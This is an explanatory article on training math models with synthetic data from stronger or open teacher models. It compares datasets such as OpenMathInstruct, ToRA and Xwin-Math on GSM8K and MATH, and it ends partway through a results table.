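# Synthetic training data from stronger and from open models, and the limits set by the seed questions

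## How is one model trained on another model's answers?

Synthetic training data is text that a program, usually a language model, produces and that developers use to train a model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pre-training), then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For mathematics, the examples are questions with worked answers. People can write these, though slowly and at some expense, and since about 2023 other models have supplied a large share of them. In this practice, which researchers call distillation, the model that writes the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student.

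The survey *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), led from Google DeepMind, describes a mainstream method for mathematics in which a model generates questions and answers that imitate a target benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare models. According to the survey, such data is easy to produce in bulk, but making sure it is correct remains hard. Developers who use the method have to choose a teacher and a seed dataset, the existing questions they start from.

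### The training step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that the written answers become more probable. Let x_i be the i-th question, y_i its answer, N the number of pairs and θ the parameters. The loss, which training drives down, is the average negative log-probability of the answer given the question:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

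The second expression splits the answer into tokens. At each position the student receives the question and the answer so far, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the next token in the teacher's answer. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest contributions come from tokens to which the student gave a low probability. *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024) sums over the pairs instead of averaging, which changes the scale of the loss but not the parameters that minimise it.

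The training formula does not take into account whether an answer is true, so training on an answer that contains a mistake makes the mistake more probable. Developers can prevent this only by choosing which question-answer pairs to train on. The answers also need to include the working. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. Its accuracy was 5.2% when it was trained to output only the final answer, compared with 20.6% when the steps were written out.

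### From a seed question to training pairs

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, print five solutions that their models wrote to one math problem. In the problem, a girl called Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, and the solver must find how much she earned. The known answer is $10. One solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiplies by 50. Another converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiplies by 12. A third calculates 12 × 50 / 60 in one line.

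To get such solutions, a developer gives the teacher a prompt and samples from it many times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. For *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) used a prompt containing an instruction, five example problems with their solutions, and then the seed question. A script extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the known one. Attempts that end in 10 go into the training set, each paired with the question about Weng. The script discards attempts with other answers, such as 600, which the teacher reaches if it multiplies 12 by 50 and stops. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs with the loss above.

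Yuan and colleagues generated 100 attempts for each of 7,473 training questions. With LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, about 53 of every 100 were correct, but only about 5 per question remained after they removed attempts that repeated the same equations. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set raised the model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The attempts came from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain did not depend on a stronger teacher. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the sampling took about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 for the original pre-training.

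Distillation in the usual sense follows the same steps with another model as the source. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) gives GPT-4 as the typical teacher and notes that, as a side effect, the filter keeps more answers to easy questions than to hard ones, because the teacher gets the easy ones right more often. A question that the teacher never solves drops out. Training set coverage is the share of seed questions with at least one accepted answer.

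The filter checks only the final answer. *Self-Explore* (2024) defends this for numerical problems, arguing that when there are very many possible answers, a correct one is strong evidence that the working is sound. This is generally reasonable, since a blind guess is seldom right. But Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and a second example in Yuan and colleagues' paper shows how this happens.

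The problem follows a German class that starts with 8 students, gains 8 more, loses a quarter of the newcomers and then 2 others, and ends with 19 after several more changes. One accepted solution subtracts a quarter of all 16 students and omits the 2 others who left, but these errors cancel out. Another gets 66 students where the count should be 76, adds 10 without any reason, and still reaches 19. The paper describes the filtered solutions as similar in quality to human ones, which is hard to reconcile with this problem, where two of the three printed solutions have errors in their intermediate steps.

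### New answers and new questions

In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) use the term "solution augmentation" for the procedure described so far, in which the teacher writes more answers to the existing questions. In "question augmentation", the teacher also writes new questions modeled on the old ones. Their prompt for grade-school problems shows five pairs of an original question and an imitation. In one original, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each; in the imitation, Aiden has $35 and buys eight pencils at $2 each and a notebook at $5. The teacher then receives a seed question and writes a similar one. The prompt contains no request for harder problems, and variety comes from the randomness of the sampling.

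Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, added a check to this method. GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, wrote a new question from a reference question, tried to solve it, and corrected the question if necessary before writing the answer for the training set. The basic method has changed little since. *CoAct* (2026) still prompts for one solvable problem similar in difficulty to the preceding examples.

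Writing questions seems to need a more capable model than resampling answers does. Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write a question to fit a given piece of reasoning. A student trained on the original data plus the resulting pairs performed worse than one trained on the original data alone. Some of the reasoning given to the model made no sense, and some of the questions did not match their reasoning.

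A new question also has no known answer, so the filter has nothing to compare against. The common substitute is majority voting, in which the developer samples k answers from the teacher, groups them by final result, and treats the most frequent result as correct. Suppose that 32 attempts at the question about Aiden give 14 dollars 27 times, 19 dollars three times (leaving out the notebook) and 28 dollars twice (counting one pencil instead of eight). The label becomes 14, and the developer keeps the 27 solutions that reach it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which used voting to pick answers at test time, explains that voting works because a question has many wrong answers and usually very few right ones, so correct attempts agree more often than wrong ones. The benefit levels off early. On grade-school problems, 16 samples gave 97% of the accuracy available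 from a large number of samples, and on competition problems 64 did.

Voting fails when the teacher misreads a question the same way most of the time, because the wrong answer wins and the student learns it. Keeping only questions on which many of the teacher's answers agree might prevent this. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues tried that on questions they had generated from competition problems, with 32 votes each. With no minimum number of agreeing votes, they had 381,000 examples, and the student scored 50.1% on held-out problems. A minimum of 16 left 254,000 examples and a score of 44.4%, and a minimum of 24 left 160,000 and 42.0%. They set no minimum in the end. The test does not separate the effect of agreement from that of dataset size, because each stricter minimum also left fewer examples. Stricter minimums probably also removed the hardest questions first.

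Majority voting is still a standard point of comparison. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the majority vote of 16 answers as its baseline and examines when eight more answers should overturn it.

### GSM8K and MATH

Most of this work draws its seed questions from two benchmarks. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic. In a typical problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total (72). Solutions take two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the dataset's makers expected a bright middle-school student to solve every problem. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem entered the dataset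 only if the two answers matched.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus, and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. For example, one problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because he can choose one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours. Every solution ends with its answer in a marked box, so that a script can find it and compare it with the true one.

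That last feature, which GSM8K shares in a slightly different form, largely explains why so much synthetic data was made from these two sets. Both have a training portion that anyone may use, worked solutions to show the teacher model, and short answers that a program can check.

Models now score highly on both GSM8K and MATH. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues got a best score of 6.9% on MATH, and they calculated that, on the trend of the time, reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 80% on GSM8K would take 10^16. By 2024 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.2% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scored 95.9% on GSM8K and 85.0% on MATH, as listed by Toshniwal, Du and colleagues. Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart, so researchers have moved to newer contests. The 150 questions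 in the 2026 study of majority votes came from competitions held in 2025 and 2026, including AIME 2026. GSM8K and MATH are now useful mainly as sources of seed questions and for understanding older experiments that measured results on them.

### Strong or weak, open or closed

A teacher's strength is how well it solves the problems it is to answer. A teacher is open if anyone can download its weights and run it, and closed if it can be used only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms. Discussions of synthetic data often fail to separate strength from openness. This was understandable early in 2024, when the best closed models were well ahead of the best open ones in mathematics. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues named that gap as a key reason why developers seldom used open teachers.

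Even then, not every closed model was strong. GPT-3.5 was closed, and it wrote the answers for two well-known datasets, MetaMathQA and the one that *TinyGSM* (2023) describes. Li and colleagues list GPT-3.5-Turbo at 34.1% on MATH and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 64.5%. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, at 28.4%. The prompts behind these figures differ, so small gaps mean little, but GPT-3.5 was clearly closer to Mixtral than to GPT-4 Turbo.

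Toshniwal, Du and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B, a strong open model that Meta released in 2024, as the teacher for OpenMathInstruct-2. The model made so few mistakes on the MATH training problems that they could not collect enough wrong answers for the largest of their experiments on bad data.

GPT-4 and Mixtral differ in both strength and openness, so comparing their data can't isolate the effect of either. To measure the effect of strength, an experimenter needs two teachers with the same kind of access, such as a small and a large Llama. Openness by itself has no obvious way to affect the student's parameters, since the training loss depends only on the text. It does affect what a developer may do with the data, what the data costs and whether others can repeat the work.

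### Two teachers, one set of seeds

The choice of questions is separate again. Yue and colleagues raised it in 2024 in a short comparison of existing datasets. They set Xwin-Math, the dataset of Li and colleagues with 1.4 million examples from GPT-4, beside OpenMathInstruct-1, with 1.8 million from Mixtral. Both, they wrote, had "narrow domain coverage", because both grew only from GSM8K and MATH. Domain coverage here means the range of subjects and task types among the questions. The same description fits a weaker closed teacher before them and a stronger open one after:

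| Dataset | Examples | Teacher | Access to teacher | What the teacher wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 395,000 | GPT-3.5 | closed | reworded questions, answers |
| Xwin-Math | 1.4 million | GPT-4 Turbo | closed | new questions, answers |
| OpenMathInstruct-1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral 8x7B | open | answers only |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 14 million | Llama-3.1-405B | open | new questions, answers |

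Yue and colleagues offered this as a description and did not test it at that point in the paper. They were also presenting a competing dataset, WebInstruct, which they built by extracting 10 million question-and-answer pairs from web pages on mathematics, science and other subjects. Their remark covers two rather different datasets. OpenMathInstruct-1 contains 1.8 million solutions to 14,447 problems but no new questions, while Xwin-Math contains many new questions, all modelled on old ones.

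OpenMathInstruct-1 has high training set coverage, with an accepted solution for 99.9% of the GSM8K training problems and 93% of those in MATH. A stronger teacher could have solved the remaining 7% of MATH, but the dataset would still contain nothing on chemistry, law or programming, because the seed questions don't cover those subjects.

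## Can data from an open model match data from GPT-4?

At the beginning of 2024, the best open models for mathematics had all been trained on answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In a talk on OpenMathInstruct-1, Toshniwal and colleagues compared Mixtral's 28.4% on MATH with 53.9% for GPT-4 and 69.7% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. They still wanted to use Mixtral, partly because its licence let others use the results freely, and tried to make up for its weakness with more sampling and better prompts. In the same year, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build Xwin-Math on a similar scale. Far stronger open models have since replaced Mixtral, so the comparison is now useful mainly for showing what a weak teacher's data lacked and which remedies helped.

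### Coverage and the number of samples

Toshniwal and colleagues compared the two teachers by training set coverage. If a teacher solves question i with probability p_i at each attempt, the share of N questions that it can be expected to cover after k attempts is

$$C(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A question that the teacher solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of at least one correct solution after eight attempts. A question it solves once in a thousand attempts has a 20% chance after 224 attempts and a 59% chance after 896. Coverage therefore rises quickly while the easy questions are being solved, and slowly afterwards. Mixtral's coverage grew only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of samples by the same factor.

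The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier paper, *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 attempted each training question once, always choosing the most probable next token, and then made ten more sampled attempts at each question it had got wrong. These raised coverage from 94.4% to 98.2% on GSM8K and from 64.3% to 83.1% on MATH. Mixtral matched GPT-4's coverage on GSM8K with almost 8 times as many samples. On MATH, it was still behind with 12 times as many, and reached only 80.1% with 224 attempts per question.

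Mixtral could catch up on GSM8K because few of those questions were very hard for it. Across all the prompts that Toshniwal and colleagues eventually used, Mixtral solved 57% of GSM8K questions in more than half of its 256 attempts at each. On MATH, it solved only 3% of questions in more than half of its 896 attempts at each, and about a fifth of the questions it solved at least once had ten or fewer correct solutions.

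In ToRA, GPT-4 covered 97.7% of the easiest MATH questions but 68.0% of the hardest, so even training data from GPT-4 contained fewer hard questions than the seed dataset.

### Prompts that raised coverage

Solutions in OpenMathInstruct-1 mix sentences with short Python programs. For example, to find the price of a $120 lamp after a 20% discount, the teacher model writes a program, an interpreter runs it and inserts the output (96.0), and the model finishes the answer in words. This avoids most arithmetic errors, but the model still has to work out what to compute.

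Five example problems can't represent all seven subjects in MATH well, so Toshniwal and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each subject, with one example from each difficulty level. They drew 32 solutions per question with each prompt, which again made 224 attempts per question. Coverage stayed at 80.1%, and the number of distinct correct solutions rose from 177,000 to 191,000. Pooling these attempts with the earlier ones raised coverage to 85.1%, but required 448 attempts per question.

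They then added both benchmarks' plain-text reference solutions to the prompts, so the teacher only had to translate each one into a solution with code. Coverage rose considerably, but many of the new solutions were copies. Some just printed the final answer. In a problem about a couple's four children, the program started from a list of the children's ages, which appear in the reference solution but not in the question. Copying took so many forms that attempts to filter it out failed. These examples are of little use to a student, which will have no reference solution to copy from at test time.

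A stronger teacher might not have avoided this. When Gou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human solutions as hints, it tended to repeat them and ignore the output of its own programs, especially when the two disagreed.

Hiding the numbers worked for Mixtral. In one GSM8K problem, Lynne buys 7 books about cats, 2 books about the solar system and 3 magazines. Books cost $7 each and magazines cost $4 each, and the solver must find the total cost.

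| Reference solution | Masked solution |
|---|---|
| 7 + 2 = 9 books | 7 + 2 = M books |
| 9 × 7 = $63 for the books | M × 7 = N for the books |
| 3 × 4 = $12 for the magazines | 3 × 4 = P for the magazines |
| 63 + 12 = $75 | N + P = Q |

The masked version keeps the numbers from the question and replaces every computed number with a letter. The teacher can follow the plan but has to compute 75 itself. Toshniwal and colleagues generated eight candidate masked versions of each reference solution. They discarded candidates whose length differed greatly from the reference solution's and any that still contained the final answer, then preferred those with the fewest numbers left.

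Masked solutions raised coverage of MATH from 80.1% to 85.9% with the single prompt, and to 87.5% with the subject-specific prompts. Coverage of GSM8K rose from 99.1% to 99.9%. All the prompts together, with 896 attempts per question, covered 93.0% of MATH.

Mixtral thus ended with higher coverage than GPT-4 had in ToRA, but it was still the weaker problem solver. It needed far more attempts, and half of them used a plan written by a person. A developer whose seed questions come without worked solutions could not repeat this.

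Masking also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. One question gives the ratio of the areas of two squares as 25:36 and asks for the ratio of their perimeters. The answer is 5:6, because perimeter grows with the square root of area. In one accepted solution, the program compared 25/36 with five fractions that the model had made up and picked the nearest, which happened to be 5/6. Toshniwal and colleagues had the impression that such solutions were rare, but they didn't count them.

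To test whether the masked prompts helped students, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 128,000 examples from the default prompts and, separately, on 128,000 from the masked prompts. On 1,000 held-out questions from each benchmark, the masked prompts raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.7% on GSM8K and from 36.9% to 37.4% on MATH. These results don't fit well with their conclusion that the gains in coverage carried over to the student. Coverage rose by 5.8 points on MATH, where the student hardly improved, and by 0.8 points on GSM8K, where it improved by 3.9. The MATH gain is five answers out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The GSM8K gain may have come from the quality of the human plans, though the experiment can't confirm that.

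### Choosing a million examples

Some questions have hundreds of correct solutions and others have two or three, so the way a developer selects from the pool matters. Suppose three questions have 400, 50 and 2 correct solutions and there is room for 30 examples. A random draw takes about 27 solutions to the first question, 3 to the second and usually none to the third. Toshniwal and colleagues instead used what they called fair downsampling, taking one solution from each question in turn, which here gives 14, 14 and 2. With 128,000 examples, switching from random to fair downsampling raised Mistral-7B's score from 74.3% to 75.3% on GSM8K and from 35.0% to 37.0% on MATH, where the solution counts are much more uneven.

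Dataset size had a larger effect. Going from 128,000 to 512,000 examples, with fair downsampling throughout, raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.0% on GSM8K and from 37.0% to 41.6% on MATH. Training for more steps brought no benefit, so the extra solutions seem to have helped, even though they were for the same questions.

About a third of the MATH solutions had no code. Dropping these for problems that also had a solution with code raised the student's accuracy from 37.4% to 39.4% when it gave one answer, but lowered it from 45.2% to 42.6% when it took a majority vote among four answers. Toshniwal and colleagues used the filtered data, giving priority to single-answer accuracy. Their final training set had about 512,000 examples for each benchmark, 1.02 million in all.

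### The results against ToRA

ToRA is the closest GPT-4-based counterpart to OpenMath, because its solutions also mix text with Python and several of its student models have the same base model (the pre-trained model before fine-tuning) as OpenMath's. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code. The last two columns of the table give accuracy by majority vote among 50 answers.

| Base model | Training data | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, vote | MATH, vote |
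|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | ToRA | 72.6 | 44.6 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | OpenMath | 75.9 | 43.6 | 84.8 | 55.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B | ToRA | 75.8 | 48.1 | 80.4 | 55.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | OpenMath | 78.8 | 45.5 | 86.8 | 57.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | ToRA | 80.7 | 51.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | OpenMath | 80.7 | 48.3 | 88.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | ToRA | 84.3 | 49.7 | 88.3 | 56.9 |
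| Llama-2-70B | OpenMath | 84.7 | 46.3 | 90.1 | 58.3 |

With single answers, the OpenMath students are level or ahead on GSM8K but behind on MATH, by 1.0 point for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest. With voting, they lead in every comparison. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of their training solutions. Voting helps more when a model's mistakes differ from one another. One of their smaller experiments is consistent with this explanation. A student trained on solutions from the subject-specific prompts did slightly worse than one trained on solutions from the single prompt when each gave one answer (38.3% against 39.1%), but better with a vote among four (44.5% against 41.7%).

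OpenMath and ToRA are roughly tied overall, and OpenMath's deficit on MATH may not be real. Toshniwal and colleagues ran their own grading script on ToRA's published outputs and got scores about 2–3% lower than ToRA reported, which is nearly the whole gap. Each result also comes from a single training run. On five other sets of math problems that neither project trained on, OpenMath was ahead on four with CodeLlama-7B, and ToRA was ahead on three with Llama-2-70B.

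Matching the results from GPT-4's data took much more data from Mixtral. Toshniwal and colleagues list ToRA at 16,000 examples, which would make their own training set about 64 times as large. But those 16,000 are only the examples GPT-4 wrote. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama models on them, sampled 64 more solutions per question from those models, and kept the correct ones. They also cut wrong solutions off partway and had the 34B model finish them. They added at most four of the resulting solutions per question, which brought the total to 69,000, and trained the released ToRA models on the full set. Toshniwal and colleagues' training set is therefore about 15 times as large as the one used for the released models. Open models wrote more than three quarters of ToRA's examples, although they had learned the format from GPT-4.

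Gou and colleagues also reported MATH scores for students trained on GPT-4's 16,000 examples alone. CodeLlama-7B scored 40.2%, compared with 43.6% when trained on the million examples from Mixtral, and Llama-2-70B scored 47.3%, compared with 46.3%. With 64 times as many examples, Mixtral's data roughly matched GPT-4's.

The GPT-4 portion of ToRA's data and OpenMath's Mixtral data answer roughly the same 15,000 questions, with about one solution per question in ToRA and about 70 in OpenMath. A student model presumably learns less from the seventieth solution to a question than from the first, so the difference in size does not show that one GPT-4 solution is as useful as 64 from Mixtral. Neither project trained a student on 16,000 Mixtral solutions, or on a million GPT-4 solutions in this format, so it is unclear how many of OpenMath's million solutions were necessary.

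### MetaMath and WizardMath

OpenMath's lead over two other well-known comparators is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about the teachers. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 answer and reword the seed questions, and also reversed questions. In one original question, James buys 5 packs of beef, each weighing 4 pounds, at $5.50 a pound, and the solver must find what he paid. The reversed version gives the total of $110 and replaces the 5 with x, which the solver must find.

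With Llama-2-70B, MetaMath scored 82.3% on GSM8K and 26.6% on MATH, which is 2.4 and 19.7 points below OpenMath. But MetaMath's solutions contain no code. When Gou and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on equal amounts of MATH data in different formats, text with code beat text alone by 29.0 points, so the format could account for the whole difference on MATH. MetaMath also trained its 70B model with QLoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

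The name WizardMath covers two sets of models. The 2023 release, which both OpenMath and Xwin-Math used for comparison, was trained on 96,000 examples from GPT-3.5 and scored 54.9% on GSM8K and 10.7% on MATH with Llama-2-7B. In its later revised version, *WizardMath* (2023) describes 418,000 examples from GPT-4, which rewrote the seed questions in two rounds to make them easier and three to make them harder. Fine-tuning the same base model on these examples gave scores of 77.4% and 35.6%. Reinforcement learning, in which reward models score the student's own answers and training favours those with high scores, raised them to 84.1% and 43.5%. An older table of results that seems to compare data from Mixtral and GPT-4 may therefore be using GPT-3.5 data instead, depending on which WizardMath it includes.

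### GPT-4 data at the same scale

In Xwin-Math, the GPT-4 data also ran to around a million examples. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and check them. Each question had to ask for only one thing, have a single number as its answer, make sense without the original question, and respect common sense, so that a number of people, for instance, would be a whole number. The method doesn't compare answers, by majority vote or otherwise, so it relies on GPT-4 Turbo being right most of the time.

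Checking the questions made little difference. Leaving out the check lowered a 70B student's MATH score from 28.9% to 28.1% with 7,500 examples and from 37.6% to 36.6% with 30,000, and had no significant effect on its GSM8K score.

Before scaling up, Li and colleagues compared the new questions with real ones by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on equal numbers of each:

| Examples | GSM8K, real | GSM8K, synthetic | MATH, real | MATH, synthetic |
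|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,880 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 3,750 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 7,500 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The synthetic questions are slightly worse in every row, but never by much more than a point, and GPT-4 Turbo can write an unlimited number of them. Li and colleagues used up to 960,000 examples for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, training a separate student from each base model on each set. Llama-2-7B reached 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH, with no sign of levelling off as the data grew. Llama-2-70B reached 90.6% and 52.8%, and its MATH score was about equal to the 52.6% of the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

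Most of this gain was in reliability. With only 7,500 examples, Llama-2-7B already produced at least one correct answer in 256 attempts for 97.7% of GSM8K test questions and 72.0% of those in MATH. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses, but the percentages changed little as the data grew, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Li and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a problem as the accuracy of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. They estimated that 960,000 examples raised the accuracy of a step on GSM8K from 78.9% to 94.2%, which would raise accuracy on a five-step problem from 31% to 74%.

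The estimate fits short problems better than long ones, where the student did worse than predicted. Li and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few long solutions. When they increased their share, accuracy improved on the harder questions and stayed about the same on the easy ones.

They also tested their 70B students on a Hungarian school-leaving exam of 33 problems. A student trained on 480,000 examples generated from GSM8K scored 22%, one trained on the same number generated from MATH scored 59%, and one trained on an equal mixture scored 65%, close to GPT-4's 68%. The teacher and the amount of data were the same for all three students, so the choice of seed questions clearly mattered.

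### Why the released models cannot settle it

With Llama-2-70B as the base model, the competitors line up as follows. The two WizardMath models also had reinforcement learning.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | Code in answers | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath, 2023 release | GPT-3.5 | 96,000 | no | 81.6 | 22.7 |
| MetaMath | GPT-3.5 | 395,000 | no | 82.3 | 26.6 |
| ToRA | GPT-4, then CodeLlama | 69,000 | yes | 84.3 | 49.7 |
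| OpenMath | Mixtral | 1.02 million | yes | 84.7 | 46.3 |
| Xwin-Math | GPT-4 Turbo | 960,000 and 480,000 | no | 90.6 | 52.8 |
| WizardMath, revised | GPT-4 | 418,000 | no | 92.8 | 58.6 |

Mixtral's data matched a small GPT-4 dataset but fell short of the large ones. That is probably the best short answer for 2024, but the comparison does not isolate the teacher's effect, because almost everything else in the table varies too. Only Xwin-Math has new questions. Each Xwin-Math student model specialised in one benchmark, while OpenMath's had to handle both. Python helped OpenMath on MATH, so its deficit there matters more, but the deficit disappears when the base model is Mistral-7B. With that base, OpenMath scored 44.5% on MATH and Xwin-Math 43.7%, although Xwin-Math was still well ahead on GSM8K (89.2% to 80.2%).

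The choice of base model can affect scores as much as the choice of teacher. Trained on the same Xwin-Math data, Llama-2-7B scored 40.6% on MATH and Llemma-7B, a model of the same size with extra pre-training on mathematics, scored 47.2%. Scores can also differ widely between datasets from the same teacher. MAmmoTH and ToRA were both trained on GPT-4's solutions, but with CodeLlama-7B as the base model, MAmmoTH scored 33.4% on MATH and ToRA scored 44.6%. That gap is three times as large as any MATH gap between ToRA and OpenMath with single answers.

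Later releases kept changing several things at once. OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, differed from its predecessor in teacher, questions and size. The revised *WizardMath* offers a somewhat cleaner test. When it used Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4 to generate data for Mistral-7B, the student scored 6.1 points lower on GSM8K and 4.6 points lower on MATH, though the questions changed along with the teacher.

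## With the questions held fixed, does a stronger teacher produce a better student?

An experimenter can isolate a teacher's contribution by giving two teachers the same questions, training the same student model separately on each set of answers, and comparing the results. Released models differ in too many other ways to allow this comparison, but several groups have run controlled experiments since late 2024. Students learned much less from a very weak teacher than from a very strong one. When all the teachers were fairly capable, a stronger teacher often produced a weaker student, and the best teacher for one student was not always the best for another.

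### Matching questions and answer counts

Asking two teachers the same questions does not by itself produce equal datasets. The filter on final answers keeps more solutions from the stronger teacher, so its student has more to learn from, whatever the quality of each solution. For OpenMathInstruct-2, Toshniwal and colleagues removed this advantage with a procedure they called matching coverage. Let Q(D) be the set of questions with at least one solution in dataset D, and N(D, q) the number of solutions to question q. Given two datasets, the procedure finds the questions they share and, for each one, the smaller of the two solution counts:

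$$Q_{\text{match}} = Q(D_1)\cap Q(D_2), \qquad N_{\text{match}}(q)=\min\big(N(D_1,q),\,N(D_2,q)\big)$$

It then draws that number of solutions from each dataset. Suppose that two teachers each attempt three questions 64 times:

| Question | Correct, weaker teacher | Correct, stronger teacher | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 62 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 51 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Both datasets now contain 43 solutions to the same two questions. The stronger teacher's success on question C and its many extra solutions to question B no longer help its student, so any remaining difference between the students must come from the solutions themselves.

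Toshniwal and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Base as teachers. The student was also Llama-3.1-8B-Base, so with the weaker teacher it learned from its own correct solutions. Both teachers answered the same 6,500 MATH training questions, and the remaining 1,000 served as a validation set. Averaged over four training runs, the student scored 37.9% with the 405B model's solutions and 30.1% with its own. Both teachers are open, so the 7.8-point gap reflects strength rather than openness, though the larger model had also had instruction training, which the base model lacked. They suspected that more of the weaker teacher's solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

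They also applied the matching procedure to two sets of solutions from the 405B model, one in the wordy step-by-step format Meta had trained it to use and the other in a shorter format they had designed. The student scored 40.6% when trained on 260,000 examples in Meta's format and 44.5% when trained on the same number in the shorter format. Changing the format of the 405B model's solutions therefore had half as much effect as replacing the model with one a fiftieth of its size.

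The format experiment also gives a rough idea of how much matching lowers the stronger teacher's score. Training on the 405B model's solutions in the shorter format gave 44.5% there, but only 37.9% after matching with the 8B model. The smaller model probably solved fewer questions, and solved the hard ones less often, so matching would have left a smaller and easier dataset. A developer who used the stronger teacher would keep all its solutions, so its advantage with an equal number of attempts is probably larger than 7.8 points, though an equal computing budget would allow the small model many more attempts.

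### Larger and smaller models from one family

An 8B base model is a very weak teacher, and developers usually choose between teachers that are all reasonably good. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 teachers from seven families, 19 of them open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each open teacher wrote one answer to each of the same 100,000 requests, which were general chat rather than mathematics. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned five small base models on each set of answers.

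They tested the students on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 requests from real users, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. On both benchmarks, a GPT model acts as judge, comparing the student's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and picking the better one. The student's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval 2 also has a score that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table averages that corrected score with the Arena-Hard score, as Xu and colleagues did.

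| Student | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 15.0 |

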